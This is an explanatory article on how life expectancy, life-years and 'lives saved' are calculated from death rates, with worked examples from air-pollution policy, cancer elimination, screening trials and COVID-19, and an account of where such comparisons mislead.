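# Small Gains in Life Expectancy Across a Population: How Life-Years and Lives Saved Are Calculated, and Where the Comparisons Mislead

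## What life expectancy measures, and the claim that days add up to lives

Life expectancy is the average length of life that a given set of death rates implies. Statistical agencies publish it every year, usually as a single figure for a newborn, and the changes they report are often small. In England, life expectancy at birth for women was one week longer in 2022–2024 than in 2017–2019, according to the Office for National Statistics' *National life tables* (2025). Policies tend to change it by similarly small amounts. *The Mortality Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Air Pollution* (2010), by the British government's expert committee on air pollution and health (COMEAP), estimated that a small, lasting cut in fine-particle pollution would add about 20 days to the life expectancy of people born in 2008.

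A gain of twenty days sounds modest, and campaigners and ministers more often report such gains as lives saved, which sounds much larger. *Minister hails local leadership* (Hardy, 2026) announced an estimate by UK100, a network of British councils, that local clean-air measures in England had saved almost 14,000 lives since 2019. A note further down the press release explains that the figure represents many people each gaining months or years of life and does not identify particular individuals.

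Suppose a country has 60 million people and a new rule adds one day to each person's life expectancy. To convert that gain into a number of lives, we first have to establish what life expectancy measures and then decide what counts as one life.

### From death rates to an average lifespan

Life expectancy is calculated from death rates, the chance of dying at each age for someone who has survived until then. In the official figures in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), a newborn had about a 0.55 percent chance of dying within a year, and a ten-year-old about 0.01 percent. The chance then rose to 0.07 percent at 20, 0.22 percent at 40 and 0.39 percent at 50. In rich countries, the risk rises almost exponentially from about age 40, so each extra year of age multiplies it by roughly the same factor.

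Demographers turn these rates into a life table by applying them, one year of age at a time, to an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns. At the 2024 rates, 553 die in their first year, which leaves 99,447. Another 40 die in the second year, which leaves 99,407, and the calculation continues until the whole group has died. The survival curve plots the share still alive at each age. It stays nearly flat for decades, with 99 percent reaching 20, and then drops steeply, with 59 percent reaching 80 and about 2 percent reaching 100.

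To get an average from the curve, one adds up all the time the group lives. A person who survives from one birthday to the next contributes a full year, and a person who dies in between contributes part of one. For example, 71 of the 98,950 people who reach 20 die before 21, and the 98,950 together live 98,914 years between those two birthdays. The total over all ages is 7,897,103 years, or 79.0 years for each of the original 100,000, which is the published American life expectancy for 2024.

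Geometrically, the same number is the area under the survival curve. Picture each life as a horizontal bar as long as the person's age at death, and stack the bars with the longest at the bottom. The right-hand edge of the stack traces the survival curve, and the area of the stack is the total time lived. With three people who die at 60, 80 and 100, everyone is alive for the first 60 years, two thirds of the group for the next 20 and one third for the last 20. The area is 60 + 13⅓ + 6⅔ = 80, which is also the ordinary average of the three ages. If S(a) is the share alive at age a, then life expectancy at birth is the integral

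e(0) = ∫ S(a) da, taken over all ages from 0 upwards,

a formula that *The cross-sectional average length of healthy life (HCAL)* applies both to real generations and to the imaginary ones described below. The picture is worth keeping in mind, because a policy that lowers death rates pushes the curve up and to the right, and the gain in life expectancy is the thin sliver between the old curve and the new one.

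Remaining life expectancy is the same calculation started later. It is the average number of further years for people who have reached a given age: the area under the curve beyond that age, divided by the share who got that far. The 2024 American table gives these values:

| Age reached | Share of newborns who reach it | Remaining life expectancy (years) | Average age at death for those who reach it |
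|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| 20 | 99.0% | 59.7 | 79.7 |
| 40 | 96.4% | 41.0 | 81.0 |
| 65 | 84.1% | 19.7 | 84.7 |
| 80 | 59.0% | 9.4 | 89.4 |
| 90 | 25.8% | 4.6 | 94.6 |

An 80-year-old in a country with a life expectancy of 79 has, on average, more than nine years left, because they have already survived the risks of dying at 30 or 60. Remaining life expectancy therefore falls with age, but by less than a year for each year lived. The second column also shows that well over half of the imaginary group live longer than the group's average, because deaths in childhood and middle age lower the average more than very long lives raise it.

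### Period and cohort figures

A baby born in 2024 will turn 60 in 2084, and nobody knows what the death rate for 60-year-olds will be then. Statisticians deal with this in two ways.

Period life expectancy is the average lifespan of imaginary people who live their whole lives under one year's death rates. The American figure of 79.0 and most life expectancies in the news are of this type. Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan of people born in a given year, which must be forecast while any of them are still alive. The Office for National Statistics illustrated the difference in May 2026 with a woman aged 26. The period method gives her another 58.0 years, using 2026 death rates for 27-year-olds and everyone older. The cohort method gives her another 62.6 years, using the rates expected for 27-year-olds in 2027, 28-year-olds in 2028, and so on. For girls born in the UK in 2024, the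 two methods give 83.3 and 90.2 years.

The gap of almost seven years between the two official figures comes from the forecast behind the cohort figure. The agency's main projection assumes that death rates up to age 90 will eventually fall by 1.1 percent a year. If they fell by 1.9 percent instead, the same girls would live to 94.0 on average, and if they fell by 0.5 percent, to 87.1. A policy gain of one day can still be estimated despite this range, because it is the difference between two tables, one with the policy and one without, and most errors about the future affect both tables and cancel out. For this reason, COMEAP judged its own estimates insensitive to future death rates, so long as the rates keep their usual exponential shape.

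Period and cohort life expectancy can differ sharply when a disaster is temporary. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Interpreting Pandemic-Related Decreases in Life Expectancy* (2021) illustrates this with the 1918 influenza pandemic. Period life expectancy for American boys was 52.2 years in 1917, 45.3 in 1918 and 54.2 in 1919. Cohort life expectancy, the average for the boys actually born in those years, was 59.4, 60.0 and 61.5, based on historical and projected death rates. The period figure fell in 1918 because the calculation treats that year's death rates as permanent, as though the pandemic returned every year of a boy's life, when the boys born that year faced it only once.

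Neither figure predicts one person's lifespan, because each is an average of widely varying lifespans. In the 2024 table, about 16 percent of people die before 65 and about 26 percent reach 90. The actuaries give the example of a 40-year-old man with a remaining life expectancy of 41.7 years, who will almost certainly not die at 81.7. A one-day rise in the average therefore does not mean that any particular person lives a day longer, and COMEAP says it does not know how the gains from cleaner air are distributed among individuals.

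### Life-years and lives saved

A life-year is one year lived by one person. Ten years gained by one person, one year gained by each of ten people, and one day gained by each of 3,650 people all count as ten life-years.

Saving a life means postponing a death. COMEAP's *Mortality effects of long-term exposure to air pollution in the UK* (2010), the public summary of the committee's work, states that because everyone dies eventually, "no lives are ever saved" by reducing environmental exposures. The phrase "lives saved" is acceptable shorthand, but it leaves out how long each death is postponed. A count of lives saved gives equal weight to a five-year-old rescued from drowning, who at American death rates has on average 74.5 years ahead, and a 90-year-old who recovers from pneumonia, who has perhaps 4.6, and probably fewer given the illness.

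Postponed deaths also appear in the statistics later. The committee simulated a permanent cut of one microgram per cubic metre in fine particles across England and Wales, assuming for simplicity that death rates responded at once. Deaths fell by almost 3,000 in the first year. The annual reduction then shrank as the people who had been spared grew older and died, and with a constant number of births it eventually reached zero. By then the population was larger and older than it would otherwise have been, and it still gained extra life-years every year. Multiplying the first-year figure by the number of years the policy runs would badly overstate the effect, which is why the committee advised against using annual deaths to assess pollution cuts.

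### Five links from a policy to a headline

The route from a rule or a medical programme to a published number of lives, or of pounds, has five links.

1. The policy lowers death rates. This assumes that the hazard really causes deaths at the rate found in earlier studies, often of other populations, and that reducing it undoes the harm.
2. Lower death rates lengthen the average life. This assumes that the reduction lasts for as long as the people whose lives are being averaged.
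3. The average gain, multiplied by the number of people, gives a total of life-years. This assumes that a gain worked out for one group, typically newborns, holds for everyone in the population (in the example, 60 million days, or about 164,000 life-years).
4. The life-years become a number of lives. This assumes that somebody has chosen how many years make up one life.
5. The lives, or the life-years, receive a value in money. This assumes that what people will pay for a tiny reduction in their own risk can be scaled up to the price of a whole life or a whole year.

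COMEAP's estimate of 20 days comes from the first two links. A large American study found that death rates are 6 percent higher for every extra ten micrograms of fine particles, so the committee calculated that a cut of one microgram lowers them by roughly 0.6 percent. Continuing to the third link and including people not yet born, it estimated a gain of about 4 million life-years for the UK over 106 years. Its experts had judged that there was a 75 percent chance the true effect was between 1 and 12 percent for every ten micrograms. That uncertainty in the first link alone gives a range of 3 to 40 days, and of 670,000 to 8 million life-years.

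*The cost of child health inequalities in Aotearoa New Zealand* illustrates the fourth link by converting the 5,210 life-years lost each year to avoidable deaths of Māori children into 66.8 "statistical lives", at 78 years per life. Many analysts skip the middle of the chain and go straight from death rates to a count of deaths, as UK100 did to get its figure of 14,000. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* describes the usual method for the last link, in which economists divide the amount people will pay for a reduction in their risk of dying this year, such as one in 10,000, by the size of that reduction.

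### Who makes the calculation

Medical researchers measure benefits in life-years. Researchers who model cancer screening commonly report life-years gained per thousand people screened. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which approves drugs for the health service in England, weighs most new drugs by their cost per quality-adjusted life-year, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Road and workplace safety regulators usually start with the number of deaths prevented and assign a monetary value to each.

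Air-quality policy uses all five links, and most public argument about them concerns air quality. The British environment ministry prices pollution by the tonne so officials can value a policy from its emissions alone. Dubey, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Air Quality Damage Cost Update 2025*, put the damage from a tonne of fine particles at £114,411, with a low estimate of £40,026 and a high one of £371,654. Deaths from long-term exposure make up the largest part of that damage. Advocates often quote figures from several links at once. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP calls on the UK to recognise air pollution* (2026) cites 30,000 deaths a year, a £50 billion cost and an average lifespan shortened by nearly two years, whereas COMEAP had put the British loss at about six months.

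The fifth link is now in dispute in the United States. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency called the estimates too uncertain, though its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved when setting limits (ABC News, 2026). Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, disputed the agency's reasons in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, arguing that such analyses had always involved uncertainty. In November 2026 the institute's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the completed and proposed repeals of American vehicle and power-plant standards would cause 95,000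 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, and put the lost health benefits at about $780 billion.

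## How a small fall in death rates becomes a gain in life expectancy

Suppose a policy lowers death rates by 1 percent at every age. An obvious guess is that people will live 1 percent longer, which for Americans would mean about nine and a half months. The actual gain is about six weeks. Demographers find it with a short rule: if death rates fall by a small fraction d at every age, life expectancy e rises by about

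gain ≈ H × d × e.

Life-table entropy, H, is the percentage change in life expectancy produced by a 1 percent change in death rates at all ages. Goldstein and Lee (2020), in *Demographic perspectives on the mortality of COVID-19 and other epidemics*, put H at about 0.15 for the United States, where life expectancy was 78.86 years in 2017. A 1 percent fall in death rates therefore adds 0.15 × 0.01 × 78.86 = 0.118 years, or about 43 days. This is an average, and many different distributions of gains among individuals could produce it.

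### Where the rule comes from

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz worked out the rule from the shape of the survival curve. The share of newborns who reach 80 is the product of their chances of surviving each year up to that age. When every death rate falls by the fraction d, the share alive at each age rises from S to S^(1 − d). At American death rates, 59 percent of newborns reach 80, and a 1 percent fall in those rates raises the share to 0.59^0.99, or 59.3 percent. The share alive at 20 is 99 percent, and it rises by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

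For small d, the increase at each age is close to d × S × (−ln S), where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding these increases over all ages gives the gain in life expectancy. Dividing by the original life expectancy and by d leaves

H = −∫ S(a) ln S(a) da ÷ ∫ S(a) da.

H therefore depends on how widely deaths are spread over the ages. *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* (Keyfitz, 1977) gives three reference points. H would be 0 if everyone died at exactly 75, 0.5 if the survival curve were a straight line sloping down from birth, and 1 if the death rate were the same at every age.

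Dynomight's blog post *Life with hazard ratios* uses Russian roulette to show two extremes of how much halving the risk of death can lengthen life. In the first, people can die only by playing the game, once a day from their 75th birthday, with two bullets in six chambers. Removing one bullet halves their risk but adds almost nothing to their lives, because hardly anyone survives many rounds either way. In the second, people play once a day from birth, with two bullets in 54,786 chambers. They also live 75 years on average, but removing one bullet doubles that to 150, because anyone who survives today faces the same tiny risk tomorrow. People in rich countries are much closer to the first group.

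The gain depends on how quickly death rates rise with age. In most countries an adult's death rate rises by about 10 percent with each year of age, and Goldstein and Lee give 8.6 percent for the United States. At the US pace, it rises by 1 percent in 0.01 ÷ 0.086 = 0.12 years, or about six weeks. A policy that cuts the rate by 1 percent therefore gives each adult the risk they had about six weeks earlier, and on average they die about six weeks later.

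### Years lost at each death

The product H × e is 0.15 × 78.86, or about 12 years. It equals the remaining life expectancy at the age of each death, averaged over all deaths. Remaining life expectancy is about nine years for a death at 80 and about 60 years for a death at 20. If a policy postpones 1 percent of deaths, and each person spared lives the usual remaining time for their age, the average newborn gains 1 percent of H × e, which is again 43 days.

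The same reasoning works one age at a time, and the policy then need not have the same effect on everyone:

gain ≈ sum over all ages of (fractional fall in the death rate at that age) × (share of newborns who die at that age) × (remaining life expectancy at that age).

Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of deaths postponed at that age, and the third term gives the years of life each postponement adds. A rough calculation from the 2024 American life table uses the midpoint of remaining life expectancy in each age band and about three years for people over 90.

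| Age at death | Share of all deaths | Years lost per death | Contribution to the average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1.0% | 69.4 | 0.7 |
| 20–39 | 2.6% | 50.4 | 1.3 |
| 40–64 | 12.3% | 30.4 | 3.7 |
| 65–79 | 25.1% | 14.6 | 3.7 |
| 80–89 | 33.2% | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| 90 and over | 25.8% | 3 | 0.8 |
| All ages | 100% | | 12.5 |

The total is slightly too high, because deaths within most age bands bunch towards the older end, but the table still shows where life expectancy can grow. Deaths before age 65 are 16 percent of all deaths but account for nearly half of the years lost, while deaths from age 80 onwards are 59 percent of deaths and account for only a quarter. A 1 percent fall in death rates would add about 21 days to life expectancy if it were confined to people under 65, and about 11 days if it were confined to people aged 80 and over.

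Medicine used to have far more early deaths to prevent. In *The impact of the major causes of death on life expectancy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2014) studied a province in eastern China where life expectancy rose from 51.9 years in 1950 to 78.5 in 2010. Eliminating infectious and parasitic diseases would have added 15.6 years to life expectancy in 1950, but 0.07 years, or about 26 days, in 2010.

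### If nobody died of cancer

In Keyfitz's best-known example, a cure for cancer in the 1970s would have prevented 350,000 American deaths in its first year and lowered the overall death rate by nearly 18 percent. But when Keyfitz removed cancer from the 1964 death rates for American men, their life expectancy rose by only 2.265 years, or about 3 percent.

Both figures are correct, but they describe different periods. At first, nearly everyone spared stays alive. Keyfitz reckoned that of 30,000 people saved from cancer in one month, only about 24 would die of something else within that month. Later, as in COMEAP's simulation, the postponed deaths occur, now from heart disease and other illnesses. Keyfitz called this puzzle the Taeuber paradox, after the statistician Conrad Taeuber. In its extreme form, the argument is that everyone dies of something, so a cure for cancer would merely give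 people "the opportunity to die of heart disease". Keyfitz thought this went too far, because the benefit of removing a cause of death depends on how long the people spared live before something else kills them. Ending tuberculosis lengthened life appreciably because its victims were often young.

More recent figures are similar. Modig, Rau and Ahlbom (2020) calculated that cancer caused 22 percent of deaths among American women in 2013, and that without it their life expectancy would have been 84.2 years instead of 81.3. The rule gives a gain of 0.22 × 0.15 × 81.3, or 2.7 years, which is close to the calculated 2.9. Eliminating deaths from coronary heart disease would add about as much. Tsevat, Weinstein and Williams estimated in 1991 that the gain would be 3.1 years for an average 35-year-old American man and 3.3 years for a woman of that age.

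All these estimates come from cause-eliminated life tables. To build one, a demographer subtracts the death rate for the chosen cause from the total death rate at each age. If 2 percent of 70-year-olds die in a year and 0.6 percent die of cancer, the rate without cancer is roughly 1.4 percent. The demographer then recalculates life expectancy from the reduced rates.

Causes of death compete, since a person who dies of one cannot die of another. The gain from eliminating a cause depends on what else is killing people, and it tends to grow as other causes recede. In Japan, the potential gain from eliminating cancer rose from about 2 years for both sexes in 1965 to 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women in 1995, according to *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*, though more old people were also dying of cancer by then. For the same reason, eliminating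 two causes together, such as cancer and heart disease, adds more than the sum of the separate gains, because people spared from one no longer die of the other.

Keyfitz instead considered small reductions in deaths, for which the gains from different causes do add up. H can be split into parts by cause. For American men in 1964, cardiovascular and kidney diseases contributed 0.084 of a total H of 0.207, cancer 0.030, motor vehicles 0.013 and tuberculosis 0.001. Preventing 1 percent of cancer deaths would thus raise life expectancy by 0.03 percent, or about a week. Keyfitz suggested comparing medical research projects by multiplying each cause's contribution to H by the fraction of its deaths that the same money could prevent.

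Against this background, a few years of life expectancy is a large gain. *Improving health* (1994) credits medical care with about five extra years over the whole twentieth century. *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care* (Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues, 2020) examines the 3.3 years that American life expectancy gained between 1990 and 2015. Public health and medicine both contributed, and progress against ischemic heart disease, which is caused by blocked arteries, made the largest positive contribution.

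### From a relative risk to days

Medical studies usually report a relative risk or a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two groups, but rarely report life expectancy. A ratio of 0.90 means the death rate is 10 percent lower. To convert the ratio into a gain in life expectancy, researchers take a life table for the general population, multiply the death rate at each age by the ratio, rebuild the survival curve, and subtract the original life expectancy from the new one.

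*Translating Mortality Hazard Ratios into Remaining-Lifespan Measures in Older Adults* (Shibuya, Kutsuna and colleagues, 2026) converts changes in death rates into remaining years of life for people in Japan. A 75-year-old Japanese man has a 97.3 percent chance of surviving the next year. If his death rate doubles, the chance becomes 0.973 squared, or 94.7 percent. Squaring the chance of survival at every later age as well shortens the time until half of these men have died from 12.6 years to 8.4.

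The short rule is usually close enough. The average American man loses 12.93 years at death, according to dynomight, so a hazard ratio of 0.90 for life adds about 1.3 years. For larger effects, the natural logarithm is more accurate than the percentage. A ratio of 0.75 gives ln(1 ÷ 0.75) × 12.93, or 3.7 years. The rule also roughly matches COMEAP's pollution estimate. Cutting death rates by 0.6 percent, with 11.8 years lost at the average death, adds 26 days on American figures, while the committee's full calculation for Britain gave 20 days.

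This conversion extends the study's result to ages and years that nobody observed. A trial might follow people in their sixties for ten years. To state the benefit as a gain in life expectancy, the researcher has to decide what the treatment does at 85, and usually assumes that the ratio of death rates stays the same. Shibuya and colleagues describe the constant ratio as an assumption and "not an empirical finding". They add that applying a ratio from one study to another population requires the two to be comparable. Comparability is often doubtful. Modig and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that five healthy habits add 12.2 years to a man's life at 50 and 14.0 to a woman's. That estimate applies a ratio of 0.26, measured among American nurses and other health professionals, to the death rates of the whole country.

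Assuming a constant ratio can also mislead within the ages that a study observed. When researchers estimate a single ratio, every death counts about equally, so the result mostly reflects the ages at which most participants died. Life expectancy also depends on how many years each person had left, so a treatment that works better in old people than in young ones will look more valuable than it is. In dynomight's simulations, the error rarely exceeded about 30 percent when the effect changed gradually with age. The error was much larger for a hypothetical treatment that worked only between 85 and 95, and the estimate had the wrong sign for one that harmed the young and helped the old. A study that enrolled only people over 70, or only people under 50, leaves more room for such errors.

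### What counts as a large gain

In 1998 Wright and Weinstein collected published estimates of the life expectancy gained from medical interventions. Preventive measures for people at average risk added from less than a month to slightly more than a year. Among treatments for established disease, clot-dissolving drugs and surgery to restore blood flow in heart disease were at the low end, adding several months, and chemotherapy for advanced testicular cancer was at the high end, adding nine years.

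They advised calling a gain large or small only by comparison with other interventions for the same target population. A month can be a large gain from prevention in people at average risk, and a year can be large in people at elevated risk. Comparing a vaccine's three-week gain with a cancer drug's two-year gain is misleading, because nearly everyone who takes the drug is already ill, whereas most people who receive the vaccine would never have caught the disease. By this standard, COMEAP's 20-day gain is ordinary for a measure that reaches a whole population.

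*Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests* (Bretthauer, Wieszczy and colleagues, 2023) pooled 18 randomised trials with 2.1 million participants. The estimated gain was 110 days for sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel (95 percent confidence interval 0 to 274), and 0 days for mammography (−190 to 237). The estimates for prostate cancer screening and colonoscopy were 37 days each, with intervals that included zero.

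The method does not use a life table. The researchers multiplied the average follow-up time by the proportional fall in deaths, and 110 days is 2 percent of 15 years. Participants could not have gained that much time on average during the trials. In the pooled sigmoidoscopy data, 14.6 percent of the unscreened group and 14.3 percent of the screened group died, a difference of three people in a thousand. Even if each of those three had gained the full 15 years, the average gain would be about 16 days. The 110 days is not a lifetime estimate either, because the researchers chose not to extrapolate beyond the trials. In the table above, Americans who reach 65 lose about eight years of life expectancy on average when they die. By that measure, a death rate 2 percent lower from 65 until the end of life would add about 58 days.

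Other researchers have criticised the estimates on different grounds. *About cancer screenings and saving lives* (Stracci, Martinelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that 10 to 15 years of follow-up is too short, and that the trials understate the benefit because many people invited for screening did not attend and many in the comparison groups were screened anyway. In the American sigmoidoscopy trial, 47 percent of the comparison group had an endoscopy. The paper also points out that most of the trials were far too small to detect a change in deaths from all causes, which the estimate in days requires. *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2025) lists eight issues with the data Bretthauer and colleagues presented.

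### Where the rule breaks down

H changes over time. Keyfitz's figures for American men fell from 0.33 in 1930 to 0.21 in 1964, and for women from 0.29 to 0.16, as deaths in childhood and early adulthood became rarer. A 1 percent fall in death rates therefore added proportionally less to life expectancy in 1964 than in 1930. H also depends on the starting age. Measured from age 60, it was 0.69 for American men in 1964, so applying 0.15 to pensioners' remaining life expectancy will badly underestimate their gain.

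Hazards rarely change death rates by the same proportion at every age. Goldstein and Lee considered a scenario in which COVID-19 killed a million Americans in 2020, raising the number of deaths by a third. The rule predicts a fall in period life expectancy of 3.94 years, but their calculation from the actual age pattern of COVID-19 deaths gives 2.94. They attribute the difference to the slightly older ages of the people who died, although part of it arises because an increase of a third is too large for the simple rule to be accurate. The logarithmic version of the rule gives about 3.4 years, roughly halfway between the two estimates. *Investigating regional excess mortality during 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* uses the simple rule to estimate the losses in Latin American countries, so its results may contain both errors.

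Causes of death are not independent either, though a cause-eliminated life table treats them as if they were. It assumes that people spared from cancer are otherwise as healthy as anyone else their age. Keyfitz thought they were more likely to be unusually prone to heart disease and other illnesses, so he regarded the calculated gains as upper limits. If cancer and heart disease are both just effects of the ageing of the body's cells, eradicating one might make little difference to life expectancy. The table can also underestimate the gain when a policy acts on a risk factor that several diseases share. A fall in smoking reduces deaths from heart and lung disease as well as cancer, but a table that removes only the cancer deaths leaves out the other reductions.

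## How an average gain becomes a population total of life-years

If 60 million people each gain one day of life, the total gain is 60 million days, or about 164,000 life-years. Whether they each gain a day depends on how long the new rule lasts and how old they are when it begins.

A gain in life expectancy at birth is the gain for someone who lives under the lower death rates from birth to death. If the rule lapses after a year, nobody gains the full day. Even if it is permanent, an 80-year-old gains less than a newborn, because three quarters of the newborn's gain comes from lower death rates before age 80. On the American figures for years lost at each age, if death rates fall by the same percentage at every age and a newborn gains 24 hours, a 20-year-old gains about 23 hours, a 40-year-old 21, a 65-year-old 15 and an 80-year-old 10. The average over a whole population with those death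 rates is about 19 hours, so the 60 million people alive when the rule begins would gain roughly 130,000 life-years in total. The figure of 164,000 is too high for them, and it leaves out everyone born later, who would gain the full day.

### One year of lower death rates

The calculation is simplest in a stationary population, where the number of births a year and the death rate at each age stay constant and nobody migrates. Births then equal deaths, and the population equals annual births multiplied by life expectancy. A population of 60 million with a life expectancy of 80 has 750,000 births and 750,000 deaths a year.

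If the lower death rates last for a single year, the total gain is

life-years gained ≈ annual births × gain in life expectancy at birth.

With 750,000 deaths a year, a one-day gain in life expectancy comes to 750,000 days, or about 2,050 life-years. Multiplying the gain by annual deaths works because the people who die in any one year of a stationary population have the same spread of ages at death as a single generation. People who die lose about 12 years of life on average, so a one-day gain in life expectancy requires death rates to fall by about 0.023 percent. Over a year, that fall postpones about 171 deaths by an average of 12 years, which also comes to about 2,050 life-years.

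A gain of 2,050 life-years shared among 60 million people is 18 minutes each. Treating the one-year change as permanent gives 164,000 life-years, which overstates the gain 80-fold. In a stationary population, this factor always equals life expectancy in years, because the population is that many times larger than its annual births. A rule that stays in force adds about 2,050 life-years each year, so it takes 80 years to reach 164,000.

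### A pandemic measured in years and in days

COVID-19 is the clearest recent case of a temporary change in death rates. In mid-2020, before the final toll was known, Goldstein and Lee considered a scenario of one million American deaths, using the age pattern of COVID-19 deaths in eight countries. The risk of dying of COVID-19 rose by about 11 percent with each year of age, a little faster than the risk of death from all causes.

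In this scenario, period life expectancy falls by 2.94 years, to roughly its 1995 level. Multiplying that fall by 330 million Americans gives 970 million life-years, far more than the actual loss. Using projected death rates for each generation, Goldstein and Lee calculated that the average person who died would otherwise have lived another 11.7 years, so a million deaths mean a loss of 11.7 million life-years. The 330 million Americans had an average of 45.8 years left, or 14.9 billion in total, and the epidemic removed less than a thousandth of that. *On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* (Locatelli and Rousson, 2022) divides the loss by the number of people and gets 13 days per person.

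The births rule comes close to the detailed calculation. If the US population were stationary, 330 million people with a life expectancy of 78.86 years would have 4.2 million births a year, and 4.2 million × 2.94 years is 12.3 million life-years. Actual births in 2020 were about 3.6 million, which gives 10.6 million life-years. Both results are within 10% of the detailed calculation's 11.7 million, even though the population is not stationary.

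Goldstein and Lee also derived a general formula for the share of a stationary population's remaining life lost to a rise in death rates lasting one year. The share is H × Δ ÷ A, where H is life-table entropy, Δ is the proportional rise in death rates and A is the population's average remaining life expectancy. With H at 0.15, Δ at one third and A at 40 years, the share is 1/800. Multiplying it by the population's total remaining years again gives births times the fall in life expectancy. Like Keyfitz's rule, the formula gives a larger loss than the detailed calculation.

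The 11.7-year figure is based on the assumption that those who died were as healthy as other people their age, but many were not. Goldstein and Lee cite research suggesting that existing illnesses had reduced their life expectancy by only about a year, which would make the estimate about 8 percent too high. Any lasting damage to survivors' health would bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

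The average of 13 days also hides a steep difference by age. Americans aged 70 to 89 lost about 0.2 years, or ten weeks, on average, counting both survivors and those who died, and younger people lost far less. Locatelli and Rousson found the same pattern when they compared deaths in 12 European countries in 2020 with deaths the year before. In some countries the loss reached 40 days at age 90, while few countries showed a statistically significant loss below age 60. Lithuanian men had the largest average loss, at 8.7 days, although their period life expectancy had fallen by 1.4 years. Spanish men lost 5.0 days and Swedish men 2.7. Finland, Luxembourg, Denmark and Norway had no significant loss.

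Comparing 2020 with 2019 ignores the usual yearly fall in death rates. Allowing for a 2 percent fall raises the estimated losses for Switzerland by 20 to 30 percent. Still, the method gives a natural scale for judging a loss. In most recent years before the pandemic, people in these countries gained a few days each because death rates were falling. The loss per person from the 1918 influenza was about 30 times the loss from COVID-19 in 2020.

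Sweden imposed only mild restrictions and lost an average of 2.1 days of life per person, while Norway gained 0.9. Locatelli and Rousson infer that stricter measures might have saved Swedes an average of up to three days each, and ask how many days of lockdown would be acceptable in return. They add that a three-day average is compatible with very large losses for some individuals, so it can inform the debate over lockdowns but not settle it.

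### What the fall in life expectancy does measure

Period life expectancy is calculated as if a temporary shock were permanent, so Munnell concluded in *Has COVID-19 Really Affected Life Expectancy?* that changes in it make no sense as a measure of the pandemic's effect. Heuveline (2023), in *Interpreting changes in life expectancy during temporary mortality shocks*, defends the measure but interprets it differently.

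Period life expectancy is also the average age at death in a stationary population with that year's death rates. A temporary fall can therefore describe the people who died during the shock and imply nothing about the future of those who survived it. On this reading, the fall is the average number of years lost per death that year, counting deaths from every cause and adjusting for the population's mix of ages. Without the adjustment, the average is

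(share of the year's deaths that are excess deaths) × (average years lost per excess death).

In Goldstein and Lee's scenario, one million of the four million deaths are excess deaths, with an average loss of 11.7 years of life each. Averaged over all four million deaths, the loss is 2.9 years, which almost exactly matches the 2.94-year fall in life expectancy. Divided among everyone alive when the epidemic began, the same 11.7 million life-years come to 13 days per person.

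The match is not always so close. Heuveline cites an estimate that 14.8 percent of American deaths in 2021 were excess deaths. At 11.7 years lost for each, the average loss across all deaths is 1.73 years, but official life expectancy fell by 2.7 years between 2019 and 2021. Part of the gap arises because the excess also included deaths from other causes, which kill at younger ages. Heuveline attributes most of the gap to the large baby-boom generations, which make the American population older than a stationary population with the same death rates. A population with fewer old people would have lost more years per excess death.

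### A century of cleaner air

A lasting policy needs a longer calculation. COMEAP estimated the effect of a permanent cut in fine-particle pollution using a table with a row for each year of age and a column for each calendar year from 2008 to 2113. The first column holds the British population of 2008 by age. Each year, every age group moves down one row and across one column, and the death rate for its new age determines how many members survive. The committee filled in the table with the death rates of 2008, then again with lower rates, and subtracted the first set of results from the second to get the extra years lived at each age in each calendar year. IOM, a British occupational health institute, provides the spreadsheets for free.

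The result depends on four choices. The committee added newborns every year, because people born after 2008 would benefit from cleaner air too, and assumed a constant number of births. It lowered death rates only from age 30, because the American study behind the estimate had enrolled nobody younger. It stopped after 106 years, when the last people alive in 2008 would have died.

The remaining choice is how long death rates take to fall after the air becomes cleaner. People who have breathed polluted air for decades do not recover immediately, and there is little direct evidence on how long recovery takes. The committee adopted a pattern from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which assumes that 30 percent of the fall in risk occurs in the first year, 50 percent over the next four years, and the last 20 percent between years 6 and 20. The three parts represent short-term effects, heart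 disease and lung cancer, respectively.

| Lasting cut in fine particles (UK) | Gain per newborn | Life-years gained over 106 years |
|---|---|---|
| One microgram per cubic metre | 20 days | 4.1 million |
| Down to seven micrograms everywhere | about 10 weeks | 14.2 million |
| All human-made particles (about nine micrograms) | about 6 months | 36.6 million |

The middle row is included because no city in the American study had an average below seven micrograms. More than 60 percent of the estimated gain from removing all human-made particles comes from concentrations below that level, where COMEAP had to assume the same relationship holds. The committee also considered complete removal unrealistic and included it as an upper limit.

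The choice of lag has little effect on the total. For England and Wales, a cut of one microgram yields 3.7 million life-years if death rates respond at once and 3.2 million if the response builds up evenly over 30 years. The gain per newborn is the same in both cases, because the benefit begins at age 30 and death rates have fallen by the full amount by then.

Because the gains build up slowly, the time span makes much more difference. If the response is immediate, the one-microgram cut gives England and Wales about 16,000 extra life-years in 2015, 24,000 in 2020 and 42,000 in 2050. The running total by 2050 is 1.25 million, only a third of the total by 2113. The births rule gives a similar long-run yearly gain. A stationary population of 54.5 million with a life expectancy of 80 has about 680,000 births a year, and a gain of about 20 days for each is about 38,000 life-years a year.

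The permanent and one-year figures for pollution differ by about as much as the two COVID-19 figures. COMEAP estimated that the UK lost 340,000 life-years to human-made particles in 2008, corresponding to its better-known estimate of nearly 29,000 deaths. Removing the particles permanently would save 36.5 million life-years over 106 years, about 107 times as many. Both figures are for the same pollution, so a reader who isn't given the time span can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

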